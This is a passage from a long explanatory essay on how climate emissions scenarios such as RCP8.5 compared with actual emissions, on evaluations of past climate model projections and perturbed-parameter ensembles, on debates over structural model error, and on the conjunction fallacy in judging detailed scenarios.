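| Rich country's energy per dollar | 4 megajoules | 4 megajoules |
| Change in poor country's energy intensity | ÷ 5 | ÷ 1.7 |
| Growth in poor country's energy use | × 4 | × 4 |

Income growth is three times as large with market exchange rates, but energy use grows fourfold either way. The higher income growth is offset only if the modeller lets energy intensity converge along with income. Stegman and colleagues tested the criticism in their own economic model and found that emissions in 2100 were 40% higher with market exchange rates. They added that technology might adjust in some SRES models and offset this increase, but they couldn't check because they didn't have those models. They also found SRES's exact assumptions unclear.

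According to Pedersen and colleagues, later research found little effect on emissions, and one critic accepted that his analysis had been wrong. They also found that emissions outside the OECD's rich countries had grown faster than in the SRES scenarios, the opposite of what the criticism would suggest. However, that comparison covers less than three decades, and much of the growth came from industrialization in China and India. The SSPs avoid the problem by using purchasing power instead.

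### What happened to emissions

Pedersen and colleagues compared each set of scenarios with actual emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018. Two members of the team, Detlef van Vuuren and Rob Swart, had helped build some of the scenarios.

| Set | Main scenarios | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 set | 4 | Above the range after 2000 |
| IS92 | 6 | Inside the range, close to the middle |
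| SRES | 6 | Inside the range |
| SSPs without climate policy | 5 | Inside the range, recently near the low end |

The miss in the first row was small. The highest 1990 scenario had emissions growing by 1.7% a year between 1985 and 2020, and the actual rate was about 1.8%. The outcome fell within the ranges of the other three sets, but those ranges had no probabilities attached, so their coverage cannot be scored.

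Some errors also cancelled out in the totals. Most scenarios had emissions growing too fast in OECD countries, while IS92 and SRES had them growing too slowly elsewhere. In IS92, energy from non-fossil sources grew by 2.8–4.9% a year, but the actual rate was 1.7%. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that models can get the total right without getting the underlying developments right.

In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) compared actual growth with individual scenarios and reached a less favourable verdict. Between 2005 and 2017, emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines collected for the IPCC's fifth assessment and 73% of the SSP baselines. Both results can be true because the range of scenarios covered actual emissions, even though most of the baselines were too high.

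Burgess and colleagues used the Kaya identity to analyse the gap. They found that it came mainly from income per head, which had grown more slowly than projected, rather than from new climate policy, which the baselines exclude. The projections of population and global energy intensity were quite accurate, and carbon intensity had fallen slightly faster than in most baselines.

The financial crisis of 2008–09 explains nearly all of the income error in OECD countries but little of it in most other regions. Burgess and colleagues point to events such as the Syrian civil war and the economic collapse in Venezuela. No baseline could have included these particular events, but some crises were likely. Leaving them all out makes a baseline too high on average, because growth tends to fall further in recessions than it rises in booms. If an economy grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks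 by 2% in the tenth, a modeller who projects 3% growth every year for 80 years will overestimate final income by about 49%.

Incomes could still catch up with the projections. If income grew 1 percentage point a year less than projected for 15 years, growth would then have to exceed the original projection by 0.75 points a year to catch up in 20 years, or by about 0.19 points a year to catch up in 80. Burgess and colleagues thought incomes were unlikely to catch up by 2040 but could by 2100.

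Twelve years is also a short period for judging century-long scenarios. Between 1999 and 2012, emissions were close to the high scenarios, and several researchers then warned that the ranges were too low. Growth slowed soon afterwards, and critics began to say they were too high.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 came from a scenario with a large population, slow technical progress and no climate policy. In that scenario, coal use rises about sixfold by 2100, and the world warms by nearly 5°C. When researchers chose it, it was near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy.

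RCP8.5 became a baseline for several reasons. It was the only one of the four RCPs without climate policy, so anyone comparing a world with policy to one without had to use it. Climate modellers also like a strong forcing, because its effects are easier to tell apart from natural variation. And of the four RCPs, it was the closest to the median of the baselines in the IPCC's fifth assessment, which gave its users some justification. But that median came from whatever scenarios modelling teams had submitted, so it doesn't measure how likely those emissions were.

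"Business as usual" is ambiguous, too. The IPCC's scenario researchers used it for a world with no climate policy, in some cases excluding even existing policies. PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021) uses it to mean current policies without significant further action, which is how a reader is more likely to understand it. The two meanings diverged as governments adopted policies and clean energy became cheaper.

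Major reports could mislead readers even without using the phrase. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans focused on RCP2.6 and RCP8.5, and the US government's 2018 climate assessment focused on RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. Burgess and colleagues write that such pairs can suggest that the world is heading for the high pathway and that the difference between the two is the benefit of climate action.

The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued against this use in *Nature* in January 2020. Emissions were already below RCP8.5, and they expected the gap to widen, because the IEA projected roughly flat emissions, whereas RCP8.5 assumed a huge expansion of coal. They recommended RCP4.5 or RCP6.0, with about 3°C of warming, as more realistic baselines. Resources for the Future likewise found that the reference cases without new climate policy in the 2020 energy outlooks had energy demand and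 emissions far below those of SSP2, SSP3 and SSP5. The IEA's errors on solar power, if anything, made its emissions projections too high.

In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt was willing to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think that doing so would be very substantive. The label makes little difference to a climate modeller studying how ice sheets respond to strong warming, but it matters much more to an economist calculating what climate policy has achieved. A 2026 article by Hausfather, Peters and Piers Forster, reprinted in Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*, estimates that progress in policy and technology has lowered expected warming in 2100 by 1.7°C relative to RCP8.5, but by 0.7°C relative to the average no-policy baseline of about 3.5°C.

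### The defence of RCP8.5

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later in 2020. They looked at cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use change, because warming depends mainly on the total amount emitted. By this measure, RCP8.5 was within 1% of actual emissions from 2005 to 2020. They found that it was also the closest of the four RCPs to the emissions implied by the IEA's scenarios up to 2050, and thought its emissions in 2100 were still highly plausible.

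The match up to 2020 is weak evidence, because the pathways had hardly separated by then. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect even their own new scenarios to stay fairly close together until 2030. The match up to 2050 depends on the land-use emissions that Schwalm's team assumed, because the IEA doesn't project them. Burgess and colleagues object that these were much higher than in any of the SSPs and made up for lower emissions from fossil fuels. Even a perfect match in 2050 wouldn't justify using RCP8.5 for 2100, since much of its growth in coal comes after 2050.

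A better reason to study high warming is that the climate may respond more strongly than expected, or forests and oceans may absorb less carbon, so moderate emissions could lead to the warming once associated with RCP8.5. This justifies running climate models at high forcing, but not describing the emissions in RCP8.5 as expected.

### What the new scenarios do with the high end

Climate modellers are starting to use a new set of scenarios for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which research groups run their models with the same inputs. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the set, judge emissions as high as SSP5-8.5 to be implausible, given the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The table describes three of the seven scenarios, with warming figures from Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*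 (2026).

| Scenario | Assumption | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C |
| Very Low | Emissions fall as fast as is plausible | Close to 1.5°C, after a peak of about 1.8°C |

The highest scenarios in the previous three rounds all led to 4.6–4.9°C of warming, and the new highest scenario, High, has about half their cumulative emissions. The low end of the range has also risen, because emissions have been too high for warming to stay below 1.5°C throughout. The set no longer includes a baseline without any climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that High is neither business as usual nor a reference for the other scenarios, and that even Medium is not "most likely".

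They still refuse to give probabilities, because they say that recent attempts, including one by Adrian Raftery, whose statistical model the UN uses to project fertility, require subjective judgements that many researchers don't share. Yet they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in the middle. These are both judgements about probability, and so was the decision to drop SSP5-8.5. They have therefore answered Schneider's question for the extremes, but not for the range between them.

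In *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues think it increasingly unlikely that emissions will follow the high pathways. But a post about the same research, *Reconsidering Paris emissions?*, warns against assigning likelihoods to scenarios, because emissions trends have changed direction so often.

In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (2026), Pielke kept only the scenarios that fit recent emissions and the IEA's near-term outlook. Their median warming in 2100 is 2.1°C, and none has a central estimate above 3°C. This is a sensible way to discard outdated scenarios, but the median isn't a forecast, because it depends on which scenarios researchers happened to write. The filter also removes any scenario in which emissions soon depart from the IEA's outlook. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*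 (2026), Pielke questions whether even the new High scenario is realistic.

Readers continue to treat the scenarios as predictions. In May 2026, US President Donald Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted RCP8.5 was wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) explains that the IPCC had published no such statement and does not develop or own the scenarios. In September, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells called the new results "forecasts" in the *New York Times*, and Pielke objected in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that they were not forecasts.

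### Doing without a single reference

In *Future energy*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Morris, Hone and colleagues (2020) argue that a single reference scenario no longer makes sense. Such a scenario was easy to write when few governments had climate policies, because "no policy" was close to the truth. Now policies, technology and public pressure are all changing, and pressure leads to cheaper clean energy, which makes it easier to demand more, so there is no obvious default future. They recommend exploring several plausible futures and comparing climate goals with those instead of with a worst case.

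Morris and colleagues' own scenario, Growing Pressures, assumes that governments and companies keep acting piecemeal, without a global carbon price. Coal disappears from electricity generation by 2100, and the world warms by about 3°C. Two of the report's five authors worked on scenarios at the oil company Shell, which has an interest in what people regard as a realistic pace of change. Morris and colleagues also test variations on this central case, so they still use a baseline with perturbed parameters, but as one of several possible starting points.

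Pedersen and colleagues think scenarios without climate policy can remain useful as counterfactuals for judging what a policy would achieve. The CMIP7 designers offer the Medium scenario for this purpose. Medium can be used to estimate only what new policies would add to those of 2025, whereas RCP8.5 seemed to allow estimates of what all climate policy has achieved so far.

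## Climate models: perturbed parameters and errors of structure

A climate model calculates how much warming follows from given emissions, so it can be right about the climate even if the emissions scenario is wrong. Researchers have checked the models and the scenarios separately for projections made since 1970. They have also run single models thousands of times with different settings, which is one of the most thorough uses of perturbed parameters in any field.

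### Seventeen projections tested

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures later observed. Fourteen came from research papers and three from the IPCC's first three reports. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the difference between the projected and actual warming trends was within the margin of error. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four overestimated the warming and three underestimated it.

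The projections also beat a naive forecast of no change. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than that forecast, they scored 0.69 on average, and none scored below zero. In the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, extending the recent trend would have done even worse than forecasting no change. By the 1990s the trend would have been harder to beat, but the team did not test the projections against it.

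Some projections missed because their authors had assumed the wrong inputs. The team adjusted for this by measuring warming against the rise in radiative forcing instead of against time:

1. Take the temperatures and the human-caused forcing in the old projection.
2. Calculate how much the model warms for each extra watt per square metre of forcing.
3. Multiply by 3.7, the forcing in watts per square metre from a doubling of carbon dioxide.
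4. Do the same with observed temperatures and the best estimates of actual forcing.
5. Compare the two results.

Suppose forcing in a model rises by 0.5 watts per square metre per decade and the model warms by 0.27°C per decade. It then warms by 0.54°C per watt, or 2.0°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. If forcing actually rose by 0.4 watts and the world warmed by 0.20°C, the observed warming was 0.5°C per watt, or 1.85°C for a doubling. The projected warming was 35% too high, but the model's response to forcing was only 8% too strong.

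After this adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The team did not rerun the old models with the true inputs, which would have been a more direct test. The adjustment works well if forcing rises steadily, but not if it jumps or levels off.

### Hansen's three scenarios

In 1988 James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published three projections from one model, and Hansen presented the work to the US Congress. They wrote that emissions in Scenario A "must eventually be on the high side of reality" and that B was "perhaps the most plausible". Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. The table gives each projection's score on the same scale as above.

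| Scenario | Growth in forcing | Score for temperature | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster than actual | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% faster than actual | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly none after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B projected 54% too much warming. Much of the excess came from its assumptions about methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that includes CFCs. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, and correcting for this (1.54/1.27) leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the margin of error. Part of the remaining excess arises because models give the temperature of the air above the sea, while the observations use the temperature of the water, which makes the models' warming trend look about 7% too high.

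Scenario C scored best of the three before the adjustment and worst after it, although all three came from the same model. The low score reflects a weakness in the adjustment, not in Hansen's physics. The oceans warm slowly, so temperatures keep rising after the forcing stops increasing, which makes the warming per watt look too large.

Hansen's model predicted about the right warming for a given set of inputs, but the inputs to scenario B were wrong. A reader in 1988 who took scenario B as a forecast would therefore have expected too much warming. Someone who judged the model only by comparing that forecast with measured temperatures would have blamed the physics and might have thrown out a good model. Hudson and Jorgenson's energy forecast failed in the opposite way, because its prices were nearly correct but it predicted far too much energy use.

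RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, said the results give reason for confidence that current models are "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". That is fair for many of the projections, but less so for several from the early 1970s. Those models left out the time oceans take to absorb heat, which made them warm too quickly. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors offset each other, as errors in birth and death rates had in the UN's 1958 population projection. One of these models scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 after the adjustment.

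Hausfather and colleagues are not entirely neutral, since one of them works at the institute where Hansen built the model, but they published their data and code. They tested only the global average. Their observations end in 2017, so the results don't show how well models anticipated the record warmth of 2023 and 2024.

### One model with many settings

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes a few hundred kilometres wide. Halving the size of the boxes in each direction makes the model more than ten times slower, according to UK Climate Projections (2010), a report on the British government's official climate projections. Clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. The formulas contain settings that nobody knows exactly, such as how fast ice falls through a cloud or how humid the air must be before a cloud forms.

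In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, researchers run the same model many times with different plausible values for these settings. Two early ensembles measured climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

A team led by the Hadley Centre, the climate research arm of Britain's Met Office, published the first perturbed-parameter study in 2004. Its model had about 100 settings. Experts chose 29 they considered important, and the team changed them one at a time, which gave 53 versions including the original. It then estimated statistically what four million combinations of settings would do, assuming that the separate effects can be added together. The team gave the most weight to the versions that best reproduced the present climate, and obtained a 90% range for climate sensitivity of 2.4–5.4°C.

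Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005), in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*, used nearly the same model but changed several settings at once. This required far more computing power, so they recruited members of the public, and over 90,000 signed up to run the model on their home computers. The published analysis covers 2,578 runs with different combinations of six settings. After removing duplicates and unstable runs, the researchers had 414 versions of the model. They then excluded six that cooled because of a known fault in the simplified ocean. In the rest, climate sensitivity ranged from 1.9 to 11.5°C, with 4.2% of versions above 8°C.

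This range is wider partly because it includes every version, while the 2004 range leaves out the most extreme 10%. Combining changes also widens it. Climate sensitivity is roughly 3.7 divided by a feedback parameter, which measures how much extra heat escapes to space for each degree of warming. If the parameter is 1.1, sensitivity is 3.4°C. Suppose each of two changes lowers the parameter by 0.3. Either change alone raises sensitivity to 4.6°C, but both together raise it to 7.4°C, compared with 5.9°C if the two increases were simply added.

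The Hadley Centre's method allowed for this division, but it still assumed that changes in the feedback parameter can be added together. Stainforth and colleagues found that estimates based on this assumption were systematically too low.

The share of versions above 8°C depends on which settings the researchers chose to vary, so it is not the probability of such a strong response. No version exceeds 8°C without changes to the setting that controls how much surrounding air mixes into rising clouds. When the changes to another setting are excluded, the share rises to 4.9%. Stainforth and colleagues concluded that they could not give an objective probability distribution. They also warned that the experts' high and low values were not true limits, because experts tend to underestimate uncertainty.

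Comparing the model versions with today's average climate did not rule out the extreme ones, which were about as realistic as other modern models. Past warming is a stricter test. In a later ensemble from the same project, versions warmed by 1.1 to 4.2°C by about 2050, compared with 1961–1990, but many had responded unrealistically to the previous 50 years of forcing. In 2021 the IPCC judged climate sensitivity very likely to be between 2 and 5°C.

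### An error that no growth rate can fix

Changing a model's settings can produce only the futures that its equations allow. Suppose someone releases 10 rabbits on an island with enough food for 1,000. The population grows by about 64% in the first year and then more slowly as food runs short. A standard formula for growth that levels off gives the number of rabbits after t years as 1000 / (1 + 99e^(−0.5t)).

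A forecaster who doesn't know about the food limit assumes that the population grows by the same percentage every year. The baseline rate is 60%, with variants of 50% and 70%.

| Year | Actual rabbits | 50% growth | 60% growth | 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 110 | 76 | 105 | 142 |
| 10 | 600 | 577 | 1,100 | 2,016 |
| 15 | 948 | 4,379 | 11,529 | 28,624 |
| 20 | 996 | 33,253 | 120,893 | 406,423 |

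The outcome is inside the range in years 5 and 10, and the baseline is within 5% of the outcome in year 5. By year 15, even the lowest variant is more than four times the outcome. Running the model a million times with growth rates between 50% and 70% would only add values between those in the outer columns.

A lower rate doesn't solve the problem. Growth of 35.5% a year gives the right number in year 15, but 46 rabbits instead of 110 in year 5 and about 4,300 instead of 996 in year 20. No fixed rate can match the actual population, because a fixed rate multiplies it by the same factor in every five-year period, and the actual factors were 11, 5.5, 1.6 and 1.05.

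The forecaster could widen the range to 25–70%, and the forecasts would then contain the outcome at every date in the table. But in year 20 they would extend from under 900 rabbits to over 400,000, and the population would still not level off in any run. A wide enough range can therefore give good coverage and hide a structural error.

Adding a food limit would fix the model, but the forecaster has to suspect that a limit exists and guess how high it is. Early data give little help. If the island had food for 10,000 rabbits, there would be about 120 in year 5 instead of 110, a difference that a rough count could easily miss. In year 20 there would be nearly 9,600 instead of 996. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake. The IEA projected that solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Any baseline that depends on a growth rate, including one for AI, can fail in either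 way.

### Measuring structural error in the UK projections

Climate modellers know that their models contain structural errors, and some have tried to measure them. The Hadley Centre did so for UKCP09, the official projections published in 2009 to help British planners adapt to climate change. UKCP09 gave probabilities for changes in climate up to the end of the century, in squares 25 kilometres wide. Its central estimate for London was 20–30% less summer rain in the 2080s if emissions were moderate.

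Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, describe how the Hadley Centre produced these figures:

1. Experts chose 31 uncertain settings in the centre's model and gave a plausible range for each.
2. The team ran a simplified version of the model 280 times with different settings, and later added 17 runs of the full version.
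3. It used a statistical tool called an emulator to estimate the results of the runs it had no time to make. With only three values for each setting, there would be over 600 trillion combinations.
4. It gave more weight to settings that reproduced past climate well.
5. It compared its model with 12 others. For each one, it found the settings that imitated that model best and measured the difference that remained.
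6. It treated these differences as an estimate of the gap between its own model and the real climate, and adjusted the probabilities to allow for it.
7. It used a regional model to add local detail.

Comparison with models from other research centres did not widen the range for global climate sensitivity, but it was worthwhile for regional results. Before weighting, the 2004 ensemble, made by changing the settings of one model, gave a sensitivity of 1.9–5.3°C, while 15 models from different centres gave 2.0–5.1°C. When the Hadley Centre changed the settings of its own model, the average result was drier summers across the UK. In the average of models from many centres, the boundary between drier and wetter summers ran through the country. A water company that saw only the Hadley results would have been too sure of a drier future.

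### The objection about shared errors

David Stainforth, who had led the home-computer ensemble, became one of UKCP09's critics. In *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013) accept that humans are warming the planet and that global models have some skill at continental scales, but deny that anyone could yet give trustworthy probabilities for small areas decades ahead.

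Frigg and colleagues object mainly to using other models as a stand-in for the real world. If all the models share an error, comparing them cannot reveal it. A dozen forecasters of a rabbit population might assume different growth rates and breeding seasons, but if none of them includes a food limit, the differences between their forecasts don't show how far they all are from the truth. Frigg and colleagues add that 12 models that are not a random sample are unlikely to represent all the models people could have built.

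Climate models have known errors in common. Mountain ranges such as the Andes are too low and smooth in the models because the grid boxes are so large. Many models produce a band of heavy rain across the Pacific on each side of the equator, although the real southern band runs diagonally. Researchers also failed to reproduce the severe American Dust Bowl drought of the 1930s, even when they gave models the sea temperatures recorded at the time.

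A wider range may not be enough to correct for structural errors. Frigg and colleagues worry more that UKCP09's probabilities are centred in the wrong place than that they are too narrow. If the true change in London's summer rainfall is well outside the range of all the models, a planner who allows for somewhat more uncertainty around the same central estimate will still prepare for the wrong climate.

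The project's scientists had admitted much of this. According to a Met Office (2009) presentation, the projections covered the major known uncertainties "apart from common model errors", and the scientists described their estimate of structural error as a probable lower bound. UK Climate Projections defends the method by pointing out that climate models start from physical laws, unlike models that only fit past data. Models from different centres also agree on many large patterns, such as faster warming over land than over the ocean. Comparing models is "the most defensible approach" as long as nobody has evidence that the climate could change very differently.

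This is a good reason to prefer UKCP09's method to varying the settings of one model and ignoring structural error, but it doesn't make UKCP09's probabilities reliable enough to decide the height of a flood barrier. Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists had to deliver a product that the project had promised before anyone had published a workable method. They also accept that weak grounds for the projections don't prove them wrong.

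### The hawkmoth effect

Frigg and Smith, with various co-authors, have made a broader argument about nonlinear models, in which effects are not proportional to their causes. In the butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until a weather forecast is useless. They argue that a tiny error in a model's equations can do the same, and call this the hawkmoth effect. If they are right, a model's long-range probabilities may be far from the truth even when its physics is almost right.

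Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that if small structural errors made all quantitative results from nonlinear models unreliable, the evidence that humans are warming the planet would be unreliable too. Scientists get this evidence by comparing model runs with and without human emissions, because nobody can observe a world without them. The argument against these models also gives no reason to trust a model for the next decade but not the next century, or for the whole globe but not for London.

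They object on mathematical grounds that the comparison with butterflies fails. In a system with a strong butterfly effect, almost all starting points near the true one lead to a very different outcome, and the gap grows exponentially. A matching hawkmoth effect would require almost all models close to the true one to go wrong quickly. But mathematicians have no natural way to measure "almost all" of a collection of equations, as they do for starting points. Finding one similar model that behaves very differently is not enough to establish the effect. Winsberg and William Goodwin had also argued earlier that climate projections concern long-run averages under a given forcing, so, unlike weather forecasts, they don't depend on exact starting conditions.

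Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms. They maintain that structural error limits a model's ability to produce useful probabilities if small changes to its equations can fundamentally alter its behaviour. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer (2018), in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, think that Frigg and colleagues underrate the statistical tools for handling uncertainty about a model's structure, but agree that these tools have serious limitations in climate science.

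The objection about shared errors doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because models can share a fault whether or not tiny errors grow quickly. The Hadley Centre's scientists agree that models do share faults. How much this matters depends on the quantity being projected. Old projections of global average temperature have a good record, which is evidence that any shared errors have been modest so far. There is no such record for summer rainfall in a 25-kilometre square in the 2080s, so planners who rely on those probabilities are trusting the models well beyond what anyone has tested.

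## How detail makes a scenario seem more probable than it is

Readers can misjudge how probable a scenario is because a detailed story often seems more believable than a vague one. Adding a detail can never raise a story's probability and usually lowers it.

### The conjunction rule

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where P(B given A) is the probability that B happens if A does. That probability is never above 1, so P(A and B) can't be greater than P(A). By the same reasoning, it can't be greater than P(B). This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not the events influence each other. Suppose an airport has a 4% chance of closing tomorrow, 3% because of snow and 1% for other reasons. A forecaster who says that snow will close the airport has described only part of the 4%.

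People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, as the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

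People who knew the subject still committed the fallacy. When doctors ranked how likely a patient was to have various symptoms, an average of 91% ranked a typical symptom together with a rare one above the rare one alone. Training in statistics helped more. When students rated the two statements about Linda on a scale, 82% of undergraduates committed the fallacy, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

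The fallacy also appears in forecasts. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results of the next Wimbledon final by probability, assuming that Björn Borg would reach it. Most of them (72%) thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. To check whether people might have read "lose the first set" as "lose the first set and the match", Tversky and Kahneman showed 56 others possible sequences of sets, and nearly all of them applied the phrase correctly.

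### Forecasts with and without a cause

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a scenario containing a cause and its effect could seem more probable than the effect alone. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to judge the chances of several events in 1983. Half the students judged the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and the other half that of a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

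In July they ran the same kind of test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Everyone chose from nine answers, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The table gives geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

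| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people | California earthquake | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The forecasters who read about Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high, even though the combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the effect was smaller for oil because a huge drop in oil consumption already brings rising prices to mind.

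Nobody judged both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman therefore call the result a "conjunction error" and keep "fallacy" for direct comparisons. But the two groups' averages cannot both be right. Either the first was too low, or the second was too high, or both, and the experiment can't show which.

Another test isolated the effect of the causal link. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second answer. When the second answer was instead that one man had had a heart attack and a different, unrelated man was over 55, 29% chose it.

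Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect by what people find easy to imagine. People find it easier to judge how likely a consequence is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion of Poland a 1% chance, and a suspension of relations a 30% chance if the invasion happens. The probability of both is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. But the 30% comes to mind first, and the forecaster may not lower it enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is.

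People don't simply report the conditional figure, though. When students estimated what percentage of men were over 55 and had also had a heart attack, the answers of those who broke the conjunction rule averaged 45%. A separate group estimated what percentage had had a heart attack among men over 55, and their answers averaged 59%.

Adding a cause doesn't always make an event seem more probable. In problems about crimes, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely on its own and isn't obvious. Students thought it more likely that a smuggler had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee. A good scenario writer looks for causes with these three properties.

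They also thought scenarios were misleading as the main tool for assessing probabilities, though they accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. A success that requires a chain of likely steps tends to seem more probable than a failure that could happen in many unlikely ways, even if the two are equally probable. But they designed their problems to produce errors, so their results don't show how often people make them in ordinary forecasting.

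### Does the wording explain the errors?

Some of the apparent errors may be sensible answers to a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) pointed out in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that "probable" can mean plausible or believable in everyday language. Readers also expect what they are told to be relevant, and Linda's biography is irrelevant if the question is only about one group containing another. The researchers gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word. Fifteen of the students broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical.

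They then asked 20 other students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists, or both. Nobody broke the conjunction rule. In a further test they kept the word "probable" but first asked how typical a bank teller or feminist Linda was, which gave the biography a purpose before students judged probability. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

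Tversky and Kahneman had already found that counting reduces the error. In a version of their heart-attack question, 65% of students broke the conjunction rule when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. The researchers thought counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of another.

The ambiguity of "probable" can't explain all the errors, because people also made them in a bet that never mentioned probability. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up on successive rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those who played for real money, 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red instead of the same sequence without the first green, even though the shorter sequence must come up whenever the longer one does. The flood and Poland tests did ask about probability,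 but people answered in percentages, which makes it harder to read "probable" as "plausible".

Gigerenzer also objected to comparing separate groups, since nobody in either group is inconsistent. Kahneman and Tversky replied, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, that by this reasoning a trial could never show that one drug works better than another unless the same patients took both. This is a good reply. Separate groups are also closer to real life, where someone who reads a detailed scenario rarely judges a bare statement of its ending as well.

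Hertwig and Kahneman later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the ambiguity. Kahneman predicted that people would still make the conjunction error. Separate groups each estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description. In two of the three experiments, they also judged unrelated "filler" descriptions, such as high school teachers.

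| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

People made the error with both wordings when there were fillers, as Kahneman had predicted, but only with the ambiguous wording when there were none, as Hertwig had predicted. Nobody had expected this pattern. Kahneman proposed that comparing several descriptions encourages people to picture a typical feminist bank teller, whereas a single description lets them think about its exact wording. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had mainly lowered the estimates for bank tellers, so choosing different fillers might make the error appear or disappear.

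Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people avoid the error under some conditions. The students who judged the chance of a flood also judged other events, so their task was closer to the versions with filler items.

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the joint study with 1,032 people. They found the error for Linda, with no sign that ambiguity caused it, but not for James, a rebellious artist's son whom participants judged as a possible artist or Republican. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* The effect is therefore real but depends on the story, so a detailed scenario won't necessarily mislead its readers.

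### When a detail is news to the forecaster

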